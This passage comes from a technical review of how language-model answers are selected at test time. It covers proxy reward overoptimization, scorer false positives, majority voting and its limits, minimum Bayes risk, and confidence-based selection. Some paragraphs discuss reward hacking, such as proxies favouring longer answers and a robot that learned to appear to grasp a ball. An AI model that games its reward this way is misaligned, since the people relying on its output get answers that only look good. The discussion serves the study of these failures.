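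One argument bounds the gain in quality using only the budget, K. If a rule is within K nats of one that ignores quality, a standard inequality for the KL divergence limits its gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. Setting t = √(2K)/σ makes this bound smallest, so the gain is at most σ√(2K).

The other argument uses only the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. They reveal nothing about the rest, so picking an answer outside the data gains nothing on average. At most 2pM of the compared answers, on average, also suit the prompt. The expected quality of the best of these is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) above the mean, much like the √(2 log n) bound for the largest of n normal draws. Together, the two limits give

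gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Aouad and colleagues show that a rule can come close to this bound. They take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair, which uses about M comparisons and ranks all the answers. Picking the highest-ranked suitable answer, as far as the budget allows, comes within a factor of √2 of the bound when K and the amount of relevant data are large. The same holds if the labels contain random errors, because each answer takes part in many comparisons and the errors average out.

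They then tested the predicted effect of M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, they sampled 600 responses and split them into 300 pairs, giving up to 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates on 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any n.

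A straight line in √(log M), the predicted form, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks with error-free labels, and about 95% to 96% when random errors changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with error-free labels, lines in √M and M explained only 80% and 57%. A line in log M fit almost as well as the predicted one. For the smallest proxy, the data could not separate the two, which isn't surprising because log M only doubles between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, √(log M) fit better.

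If the law is right, extra preference data has steeply diminishing returns. Doubling √(log M) requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion. But ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates, because Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow like log(pM), and best-of-n uses about log n − 1 nats.

The law doesn't determine what n to use for a particular dataset. The upper bound and the construction give similar quality but level off at very different values of n. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the gain the construction guarantees stops growing at about 2,000 candidates, while the upper bound keeps rising until about 1.6 million. For real prompts, p is also unknown.

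The simplified model also explains a plateau in quality better than a decline. In the proof, the proxy gives the average score to every answer outside the data, so it never overrates one. A trained reward model estimates the quality of unfamiliar answers, and when it overestimates, selecting from more candidates can make the chosen answer worse.

Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, and nobody has those scores when choosing n for a question without a checker.

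### Right answers with wrong reasoning

In the mathematics experiments, a candidate counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. But a solution can reach the right answer by a guess or through two errors that cancel out. To find such cases, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step, looking for logical errors, miscalculations, misunderstood concepts and skipped steps. (Their "false positives" are solutions with a correct final answer but flawed reasoning, so the term differs from the false-positive rate used here.) In one solution, the model assumed the values of a function at three points without giving a reason and still got the right answer.

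In tests of Llama and Qwen models on problem sets of different difficulty, accuracy generally rose as the number of candidates increased to as many as 256, whether measured by the final answer or the whole solution. But the gap between the two measures remained, and choosing the highest-scoring candidate from a larger sample did not eliminate solutions that had correct final answers but flawed reasoning. These made up a larger share of the solutions with correct answers on harder problem sets, and models specialised in mathematics produced fewer of them than general models did.

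Flawed solutions inflate coverage most, because one matching answer is enough to count a problem as solved. Answers in AIME, one of the contests Wang and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. When Wang and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, the difference between coverage and best-of-n was much smaller. Part of the selection gap measured with answer keys therefore comes from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which nobody would want selected.

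Brown and colleagues had found a smaller share of flawed solutions on easier problems. They read 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer. The reasoning was sound in 96 and flawed in 6, and the other 3 belonged to a problem whose listed answer was wrong. Difficulty probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, so the share of flawed solutions may differ for current systems.

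Such solutions can also affect the scorer. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training solutions by the final answer alone, so some with flawed reasoning counted as correct. A scorer trained this way learns to predict whether the final answer will match the reference answer, which is not enough if the user needs a proof or a plan that works. Wang and colleagues tried using several models as judges to find the flawed solutions, but even GPT-4o, the strongest, did poorly.

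### What a gold scorer cannot show about people

A gold model shows how far a proxy departs from the labels it learned from. Gao, Schulman and Hilton say the main limitation of their design is that it leaves out a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Human raters sometimes choose an answer that only looks right. The paper's example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

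A gold model's mistakes can also carry over to the proxy. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy trained on its labels learns to favor them, and the gold model then scores the longer winners as better. The measured curve would keep rising while readers were getting worse answers. Human labels also contain errors unlike those Aouad and colleagues added, which were independent across comparisons and so average out over many of them. If most raters favor the same confident tone, more ratings reinforce that error in the proxy. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

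Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human ratings. They prove that if we gently shift probability towards answers with higher scores, the gain in quality is approximately

A√K + BK.

This has the same form as the gold-score curve, with A in place of α and B in place of −β. A is √2 times the covariance of score and quality, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. B can be positive or negative, so the formula doesn't imply that quality eventually falls.

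They tested it on existing summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. In most of the tests, they used one person's rating as the score and the average of the others' ratings as the true quality. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the rest. Including B reduced the average prediction error by 6% to 34%, depending on the dataset. However, they checked the predictions only up to a KL divergence of 0.10 nats, which is less than the roughly 0.19 nats that results from choosing the better of two candidates.

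## Is checking an answer easier than producing it?

A scorer is useful only if it can recognise good answers. Many researchers expect it to, because checking an answer often takes less work than producing one. Sudoku is the usual example. Solving a puzzle can take many false starts, but anyone can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits. Counterexamples can also be hard to find and easy to check. In the 17th century, Fermat believed that every number of the form 2^(2^k) + 1 was prime. Nearly a hundred years passed before Euler disproved this by factoring the k = 5 case, but anyone can confirm his result, 4,294,967,297 = 641 × 6,700,417, with one multiplication.

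NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. But a problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture is no evidence that checking is easy for other problems. For example, it's easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Turing proved that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops.

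### Two quantities with the same name

Researchers use "generation-verification gap" for two quantities. Saad-Falcon and colleagues use it for the selection gap. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, use it for the improvement in accuracy from filtering a model's answers with a scorer, often the model itself. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call this improvement "verifier gain", a clearer name.

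Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with one attempt each. With 16 candidates per question, at least one is correct for 90 questions. The model then judges its own candidates and returns a correct one for 60 questions. The gain is 60 − 40 = 20 points, and the selection gap is 90 − 60 = 30. With a better scorer, the gain might be 35 and the selection gap 15. Better selection therefore raises the gain and shrinks the selection gap, yet a paper might report a large value of either as a large generation-verification gap.

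For a scorer that accepts or rejects answers, the gain is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus p, the share of all answers that are correct. Using the formula for accepted answers from earlier, this is

gain = p(1 − p)(TPR − FPR) / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR).

The gain is positive whenever the scorer accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. The scorer doesn't have to be better at judging than the model is at answering. If p = 0.5, a poor scorer that accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones still adds 10 points. A scorer can also have high accuracy and add nothing. If a model is right 90% of the time, a scorer that accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time.

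### Which answers are easy to check

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples ranging from answers that are easier to check than to produce to answers that are harder to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. The advice to eat only bison and broccoli takes a moment to write, but finding out whether the diet is good for people would take years, because the only real test of such a plan is to carry it out.

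A long report is also difficult to check because it can omit something important. If a report on a drug omits one side effect that would change its conclusion, a reader can check every sentence against its source and find no error. To notice the omission, the reader has to know the literature or search it again, which is much of the work of writing the report. Confirming the omission is easy once someone has pointed it out.

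A scorer's small errors also add up over a long report. If it wrongly flags 1% of true statements, independently of one another, it will flag at least one statement in 87% of entirely correct 200-statement reports. If it ignores isolated flags to avoid this, it will miss reports with a single serious mistake.

Some preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics contest and a good set of tests for a program. For the request "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players would help, but someone would still have to look up a name that isn't on it.

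### Difficult questions and strong writers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how a scorer's errors depend on the question and on the model that wrote the answer. They used 4,444 mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning questions with known answers. Fifteen models, from small open ones to GPT-4o, each wrote 64 answers per question. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all fifteen, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict of correct or incorrect. The researchers defined a question's difficulty by the models' average success rate on it.

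The scorers accepted more of the correct answers on easier questions, but their false-positive rate had no clear relationship with difficulty. Their written reasoning shows that they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, so a mistake in their own solution could make them reject a correct answer. On hard questions, 39% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake. Checking an answer this way is no easier than producing one, because the scorer has to solve the problem too.

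The strength of the model that wrote the answer mainly affected the false-positive rate. When scoring mathematics answers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If both models were right half the time and the scorer accepted every correct answer, keeping only the accepted answers would raise accuracy to 76% for the weak model but only to 55% for the strong one.

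Zhou and colleagues found that weak models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which leaves little for the scorer to detect. Errors in the answer keys may also contribute. The key is more likely to be wrong when a strong model's answer differs from it than when a weak model's answer does, so a scorer that accepts the strong model's answer may be right.

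Filtering helps weak models more because their errors are easier to catch. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

A stronger scorer helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where judging accuracy rose steadily with the scorer's own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and found that GPT-4o had little advantage as a scorer on very easy or very hard mathematics problems, or on strong models' answers. Neither scorer adds much in these cases, so a small one can replace a large one.

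The prompt can also make a scorer look weaker than it is. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares small open models with the strongest models as judges of proofs. The small models were at most about 10% less accurate, but up to about 25% less consistent when they judged the same proof repeatedly. A set of specialised prompts, found by automated search, raised the small models' accuracy by up to 9.1%. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-35B judged proofs about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

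### Models judging their own answers

Song and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could improve by training on its own answers that it judged correct. They sampled 128 answers per question from models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and had each model judge its own. On mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from this. Larger models did gain, and with suitable prompts, those trained with more computation achieved a larger share of the possible improvement.

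They also tested the models on 4 × 4 sudoku puzzles. Checking such a grid takes only a few comparisons, yet only the largest models benefited from filtering. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points with filtering, while the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. So a quick check helps only if the model can carry it out reliably.

When Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of filtering and training on mathematics, the gain fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Accuracy with one attempt had improved, but the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts had declined. They suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training made those answers even less likely. This kind of training could therefore make the pool worse for someone who plans to draw hundreds of candidates.

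Lu and colleagues studied newer models, including ones trained to reason at length. They tested 37 models on nine sets of questions and compared how well models judged their own answers, those of related models, and those of other model families. To check whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, they tested 144 pairs of a writer and a scorer. In each pair, the writer produced answers until the scorer accepted one, up to a limit of ten. Pairs with a higher calculated gain generally improved more.

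Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging answers from other model families. Stronger models did not gain more from judging their own answers, and for two families of reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the gain was close to zero. Lu and colleagues suggest that these models already check their work while writing. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Counting phrases is a rough measure, but the explanation is plausible because a second check by the same model adds little if it repeats the first.

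Lu and colleagues also found that scorers accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. They measured resemblance by converting the solutions to lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. They advise choosing a scorer that reasons differently from the model that wrote the answer. However, a strong model that judges other model families is mostly judging weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch and whose accuracy has more room to improve. This may explain part of the advantage they attribute to differences in reasoning.

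*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives an example that supports this. Human experts marked every step in proofs written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, and the three models then judged the same steps. GPT-5 missed more of Gemini's errors than of its own. All three models most easily caught the errors of Claude, the weakest of the three. For GPT-5, then, the strength of the writer mattered more than whether the proof was its own.

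The same experiment gives limited evidence that checking is easier. On most problems, each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that marked every step as correct would get the same percentage for both, so a higher percentage for judging means only that the model rejected more wrong steps than correct ones. That is useful, but the model may still miss most of its errors.

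### Facts and stories

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied how language models acquire the separate abilities to produce a fact and to recognise it. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. After each pass through the data, they asked the models to state the facts and to judge whether proposed answers were right. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them. When training continued on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the original facts declined faster than their ability to recognise them.

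The gap therefore depends on how often a fact appears in the training data. A model that has seen a fact too rarely can neither produce nor recognise it. With more exposure, it can recognise the fact but not produce it, and with enough, it can do both and the gap closes. Davidson and colleagues found the same order in commercial models when they tested them on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models did best on the widely reported share prices and worst on the lottery numbers. More reasoning effort did not close the gap.

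For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it treated its own answers the same way, keeping only those it accepted would raise its accuracy to 87%. But the researchers had made up the wrong scores, and a model's own wrong answers are ones it was already likely to give, which may make them harder for it to reject. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers to trivia questions, and the gain was less than one point for every listed model size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The two studies used different models and questions, so the source of the wrong answers may not explain the whole difference.

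Checking an answer can also be harder than producing it. Davidson and colleagues took models that had learned an invented fact and trained them on a new version with a different answer. The models then gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one, because nothing in the training data indicated that the old one was now wrong. Such a model would do better to answer once than to choose between two candidates it considers equally correct. Commercial models had a milder form of this problem with weekly music charts. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the same position in a neighbouring week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

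Work whose quality is a matter of taste may also be easier to judge than to produce. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), two small Qwen models each wrote several stories per prompt, compared every pair and returned the story that won most often. GPT-5.2, which the paper used as the measure of true quality, preferred these stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew with the number of candidates and was larger for the larger model.

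This could mean only that Qwen and GPT-5.2 have the same preferences. But Motwani and colleagues also trained the smaller model on its own comparisons, introducing the criteria for a good story one at a time. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons, so its judgements carried some information about human taste. Training on absolute scores from a fixed list of criteria worked less well, as the scores kept rising but the stories did not consistently improve.

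### What to measure before relying on a scorer

To find out whether selection will help on a task, someone has to grade a sample of answers. The answers should come from the model that will write the candidates, because planted errors may be easier to spot than the model's own. The grades give p, and comparing them with the scorer's verdicts gives the true-positive and false-positive rates. The gain can be calculated from these three numbers. Grading several candidates per question also makes it possible to estimate coverage and the selection gap. When the gain is small, a large selection gap means that the scorer is the problem, while a small one means that the model rarely produces a correct answer when its first attempt fails, so a better scorer would not help much.

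The sample has to be fairly large if correct answers are rare. If a scorer accepts 10 of 100 wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If 5% of candidates are correct and the scorer accepts 90% of those, then anywhere from 21% to 49% of the answers it accepts could be correct.

Hard and easy questions need separate error rates, because scorers reject more correct answers on hard ones. The error rates also need to be measured again after switching to a stronger model for writing answers. Its answers will be right more often, but the scorer may accept a far larger share of the wrong ones.

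For long reports, graders who only read the candidates may miss the same omissions as the scorer, so at least some graders need to research the question independently before they see the answers. For plans, even this research gives only an expert's prediction. The scorer's real false-positive rate remains unknown until people try some of the plans it accepted.

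## Can the samples themselves show which answer is right?

A reward model or a model judge rates finished candidates. Other selection rules use only information already available from sampling, such as how many candidates agree or how confident the model was at each token. Most of these rules need little extra computation, but they rely on evidence from the same model that makes the mistakes.

### Voting on the final answer

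*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced self-consistency. The method uses chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model writes n solutions at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies. A short program then extracts the final answer from each solution and returns the most common one.

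Only the final answers are counted, so two solutions that reach 18 by different routes are two votes for 18. Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because correct solutions, however varied, should end in the same answer, while mistakes should lead to different ones.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" tested voting on PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a single answer at temperature zero was right 56.5% of the time, and a vote among 40 samples was right 74.4%. Voting raised the accuracy of UL2-20B, a much weaker model, from 4.1% to 7.3%.

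They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the solution, adjusted for length. Accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with the plain vote, because the model had assigned similar probabilities to nearly all its solutions. Accuracy fell to 22.1% when they chose the answer whose solutions had the highest average probability. An average ignores how many solutions reached the answer, so a wrong answer that occurs once can win by a small margin.

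### Why more votes can make a mistake more certain

Suppose a model gives one answer to a question with a higher probability than any other. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes gets closer to its probability as the number of samples grows. Once every share differs from its probability by less than half the gap between the two highest probabilities, the most probable answer must be in the lead. So with enough samples, the vote almost always returns that answer.

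This argument holds whichever answer is correct. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) gives a short proof of this kind, and Bay and Yearick work out what it implies for a whole benchmark. As samples are added, the accuracy of the vote on each question tends to 100% if the model's most common answer is right and to 0% if it is wrong. Accuracy on the benchmark therefore tends to the share of questions on which the most common answer is right. Bay and Yearick call this share the modal ceiling, after the mode, the statistical term for the most common value.

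For example, suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 25% of the time. The other 35% of its answers are scattered so widely that practically none occurs twice. If ties are broken at random, the results are:

| n | Coverage | The vote returns the right answer | The vote returns the common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 40% |
| 10 | 94% | 28% | 72% |
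| 25 | 99.9% | 17% | 83% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 3% | 97% |

The vote picks the right answer slightly more often at first, because the scattered answers get one vote each and no longer win. After that, more samples only make the vote more likely to return a wrong answer. With 100 candidates, about 25 are correct, but the vote almost always returns a wrong one.

Now suppose the model is right 30% of the time, and the other 70% is spread evenly over 14 wrong answers at 5% each. The model is usually wrong, but the right answer is still six times as likely as any single wrong one. The vote is right more than 90% of the time with 25 candidates and more than 99.9% of the time with 100. So the right answer can win without a majority, as long as the errors are spread across different answers.

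The number of samples the vote needs depends mostly on how close the race is. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the expected lead after n samples is n(p₁ − p₂), and its standard deviation is roughly √(n(p₁ + p₂)). For the lead to be two standard deviations, which gives the more common answer about a 98% chance of winning, n must be about

4(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)².

This is about 120 samples for the first example, but it would be 6,000 if the two answers had probabilities of 31% and 29%. Bay and Yearick suggest a simpler guide, which is that the vote settles when the number of samples roughly equals the effective number of different answers. They calculate that number as one divided by the sum of the squared probabilities. For the first example, this gives fewer than five samples, which is far too few because the formula ignores the gap between the leading answers.

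### How much voting recovers

Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling on published samples from older, small models. In one set, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had answered each of the 500 MATH-500 problems 256 times. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Coverage rose to 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% by about 64 samples. Voting was therefore much more accurate than a single sample, but it left a selection gap of 43 percentage points.

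The model gave the right answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems. So most of the vote's accuracy came from problems like the second example, where the right answer won without a majority because the errors were scattered.

Bay and Yearick used the logs of Brown and colleagues' GSM8K experiment, which had 10,000 samples per problem. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was right 77% of the time with one sample. Voting raised this to 87%, while coverage was 100%. For the 70-billion-parameter version, voting raised accuracy from 93% to 97%.

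As more samples are added to a vote, accuracy on a whole benchmark can stay flat because it rises towards 100% on some problems and falls towards zero on others. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for the small models it tested, a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most problems in a set of hard science questions. A test on 151 problems set aside in advance confirmed the proportion. Neither the level of agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about its tokens could identify these problems, so neither signal could be used to vote only where it helps.

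Voting helps newer models less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested voting among five samples on questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. When leading models such as GPT-5 got a question wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer all five times. Over 1,037 questions, voting corrected 18 of GPT-5's first answers and made no correct answer wrong. Small models gained more, 3.9 to 4.9 percentage points, but voting also made many of their correct answers wrong. For one 7-billion-parameter model, it corrected 98 answers and made 58 wrong. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) also finds that gains on modern models level off early, and that accuracy sometimes declines with many samples.

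Longer reasoning may be part of the cause. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. This reduces the scatter among wrong answers that lets a right answer win with less than half the votes. Overall, the matching errors hurt voting less than one might expect, because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the result.

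Another method might replace the majority's answer when it is wrong, but it might also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting these two outcomes separately, since overall accuracy shows only the difference between them. It compares three methods on competition mathematics: extra reasoning by the same model, running programs, and reasoning by another model. Using a stronger model this way could improve a weaker model's results, but the comparison did not show that this was better than using the stronger model alone.

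### A separate limit on measuring accuracy

Bay and Yearick describe a second ceiling, which limits how precisely repeated sampling can measure a model's benchmark score. It does not affect which answer a vote returns.

A benchmark is a sample of problems of a certain kind, and problems differ in difficulty. A thousand attempts at one problem reveal a lot about that problem but little about the others. Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same problem, where each result is either right or wrong and the problem is drawn at random. For measuring average accuracy, n attempts per problem are then worth only

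n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This can never exceed 1/ρ. In the logs they studied, ρ was between about 0.4 and 0.6, so even 10,000 attempts per problem were worth only about two.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 problems from MATH, average accuracy was 0.27 and ρ was 0.48. One attempt per problem gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and 10,000 attempts per problem reduce it only to 2.7. Doubling the number of problems, still with one attempt each, would reduce the error by about as much.

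The vote levels off because it has found the model's most common answer, not because repeated attempts are correlated. The correlation comes from differences in difficulty between problems. For a fixed problem, Bay and Yearick found almost no dependence between attempts beyond the problem's own success rate. Higher temperatures or more varied prompts might change which answer is most common. Bay and Yearick planned a test of this but did not run it.

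### Votes on free text

Counting votes requires answers that can match exactly, as numbers and multiple-choice letters can. Two good summaries of a report will rarely be identical. For programs, one solution is to run all the candidates on the same inputs, group those that give the same outputs, and return a program from the largest group.

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to any text by putting all the candidates into one prompt and asking the model to pick the response most consistent with the others. On mathematics this did about as well as counting votes. With eight samples from Google's PaLM 2-L, accuracy on GSM8K was 90.2%, against 90.4% for an ordinary vote and 85.7% for a single answer at temperature zero. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers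 rated truthful by a model trained on human labels rose from 62.1% to 67.7%.

Judging agreement may be easier than judging correctness. The model picked the same response as an ordinary vote more often than it solved the problems. But it has to read every candidate at once, and on GSM8K its accuracy fell when the number of candidates rose from 8 to 16. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble with long prompts and counting. On summaries, asking for the most detailed response improved the scores more than asking for the most consistent one. The scores measured overlap with a reference summary, so this may partly reflect the effect of length on the scores.

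Minimum Bayes risk is an older method, which *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) traces to a 2004 paper by Kumar and Byrne. It replaces exact matches with a measure of similarity, u. The method compares every candidate with all the others and returns the candidate y with the highest average similarity:

average similarity of y = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ u(y, y′), summed over the other candidates y′.

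Suppose four candidates list the side effects of a drug. The first lists nausea and headache, the second nausea, headache and rash, the third nausea and rash, and the fourth only dizziness. An ordinary vote is a four-way tie because no two lists match. The similarity of two lists can instead be measured as the number of effects they share divided by the number of different effects in both. The three-item list then has an average similarity of 0.44 to the other three, the two-item lists have 0.33 each, and the list with only dizziness has 0. The method returns the three-item list because its average is highest. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (2024) describes this choice as the most central point among the samples.

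If u is 1 when two final answers are identical and 0 otherwise, the method becomes self-consistency, as *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) shows that several other recent methods are also special cases, although the papers that introduced them did not mention the connection.

The choice of similarity measure matters. Common measures are trained models that compare the meaning of two sentences. In *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*, Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) instead used a model judge that rates one candidate while treating another as the reference answer. On two benchmarks of everyday requests, choosing answers this way did better than a single answer at temperature zero, best-of-n with a judge that sees no reference, or simpler similarity measures. But it requires many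 comparisons, since 64 candidates form 4,032 ordered pairs.

These methods have the same weakness as voting. As n grows, their choice converges on whatever is most typical of the model's answers. If most of the candidates contain a common misconception, the most central one probably will too. And if one candidate in 50 points out a serious problem with a plan, these methods penalize it for differing from the others.

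For tasks whose answers have a suitable structure, *Task-Awareness* describes a variant that computes the answer with the lowest expected error directly, and finds that this does better than picking one of the samples. For example, if the task is to estimate a number and answers are scored by squared error, the best choice is the average of the samples. Coverage doesn't limit such a rule, since the average can be right even when every sample is wrong.

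### How confident the model was

A model's token probabilities provide another signal. At each step, the model is more confident if it puts nearly all the probability on one token than if it spreads it over many. Unlike voting, measuring this confidence gives each candidate its own score, so it also works for programs and essays.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far each distribution is from one that gives every token the same probability. For an answer of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, they define

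self-certainty = −(1/(T·V)) · Σ log(V · p),

where the sum runs over every position in the answer and every token in the vocabulary, and p is the probability the model gave that token at that position. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give 0. One token at 70% and the others at 10% each give 0.43, and one token at 97% and the others at 1% each give 2.1.

A simpler measure is the average log-probability of the tokens the model wrote. Kang and colleagues found that it favoured longer responses and responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it scores highly on this measure. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores and had little relation to length.

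Kang and colleagues tested self-certainty on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On MATH with 64 candidates, the candidate with the highest self-certainty was right 56.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for a single sample and 63.4% for an ordinary vote. Confidence helped less than voting, and they say this holds generally for questions with a unique answer. Weighting the votes by confidence rank gave 64.1%. As with PaLM, choosing the answer with the highest average confidence did badly, and its accuracy fell from 46.9% with 8 candidates to 32.9% with 64. More samples bring more rare answers, and one confident solution is enough to give a rare answer a high average.

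Self-certainty is more useful where voting is impossible. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing by self-certainty did better than taking a single answer at temperature zero for both models tested. Universal self-consistency helped only the larger model.

### Confident mistakes on hard problems

Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, found that this signal can reverse on hard problems. They measured the confidence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on LiveCodeBench. Correct programs had higher average confidence than wrong ones over all the problems, but on those the model solved less than 20% of the time, wrong programs averaged 9.03 and correct ones 8.79. The wrong programs' scores were also more spread out, with a long tail at the top, and best-of-n picks the sample with the highest score.

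The overall pattern probably comes partly from differences between problems, since models are both more confident and more often correct on easy ones. But a selection rule compares candidates for the same problem, so it can't benefit from those differences.

Kong and colleagues suggest that a model that is confident from the start of a hard problem has often committed to one approach too early. Their score, which they call consilience, therefore rewards confidence at the end and penalises it at the beginning:

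score = final confidence − α · initial confidence.

Confidence at each token is the negative average log-probability of the five most probable tokens. This is high when one token dominates, because the other four then have very low probabilities. In the main version, the initial and final parts are each 20% of the reasoning, α is 3, and the calculation excludes the first 5% of tokens and the final answer that follows the reasoning.

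With 64 candidates per problem, choosing one at random gave GPT-OSS-120B an accuracy of 65.7% on LiveCodeBench. Consilience raised this to 69.7%, while choosing by average confidence lowered it to 64.5%. On a set of contest mathematics problems, average confidence lowered the smaller GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 76.5% to 68.0%, while consilience raised it to 78.0%.

The gains came mainly from problems of medium difficulty. When Kong and colleagues divided LiveCodeBench into equal thirds by difficulty, consilience selected a correct answer on 88.6% of the medium problems, compared with 74.9% for average confidence. On the hard problems, the figures were 17.2% and 13.4%. Almost any rule worked on the easy problems.

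They also used it inside a software agent, sampling 32 versions of each large edit and keeping the one with the best score. GPT-OSS-120B resolved 26.9% of SWE-bench Verified issues, up from 23.0%, and a stronger coding model resolved 67.3%, up from 65.3%. The stronger model's run took 18 hours instead of 8.

Small changes to the score affect accuracy a lot. When the calculation included the final answer as well as the reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 62.2%, again worse than choosing at random. Kong and colleagues chose α and the other main settings using a different model before testing the others, so they are less likely to have fitted the settings to the results.

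Althoubi's results also suggest caution about using a model's confidence to choose an answer. With the same model weights, a higher probability for the final answer was associated with correctness when reasoning was off and with error when it was on. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of confidence-weighted voting method, dataset and model, and none beat the plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons.

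### Selecting before the answer is finished

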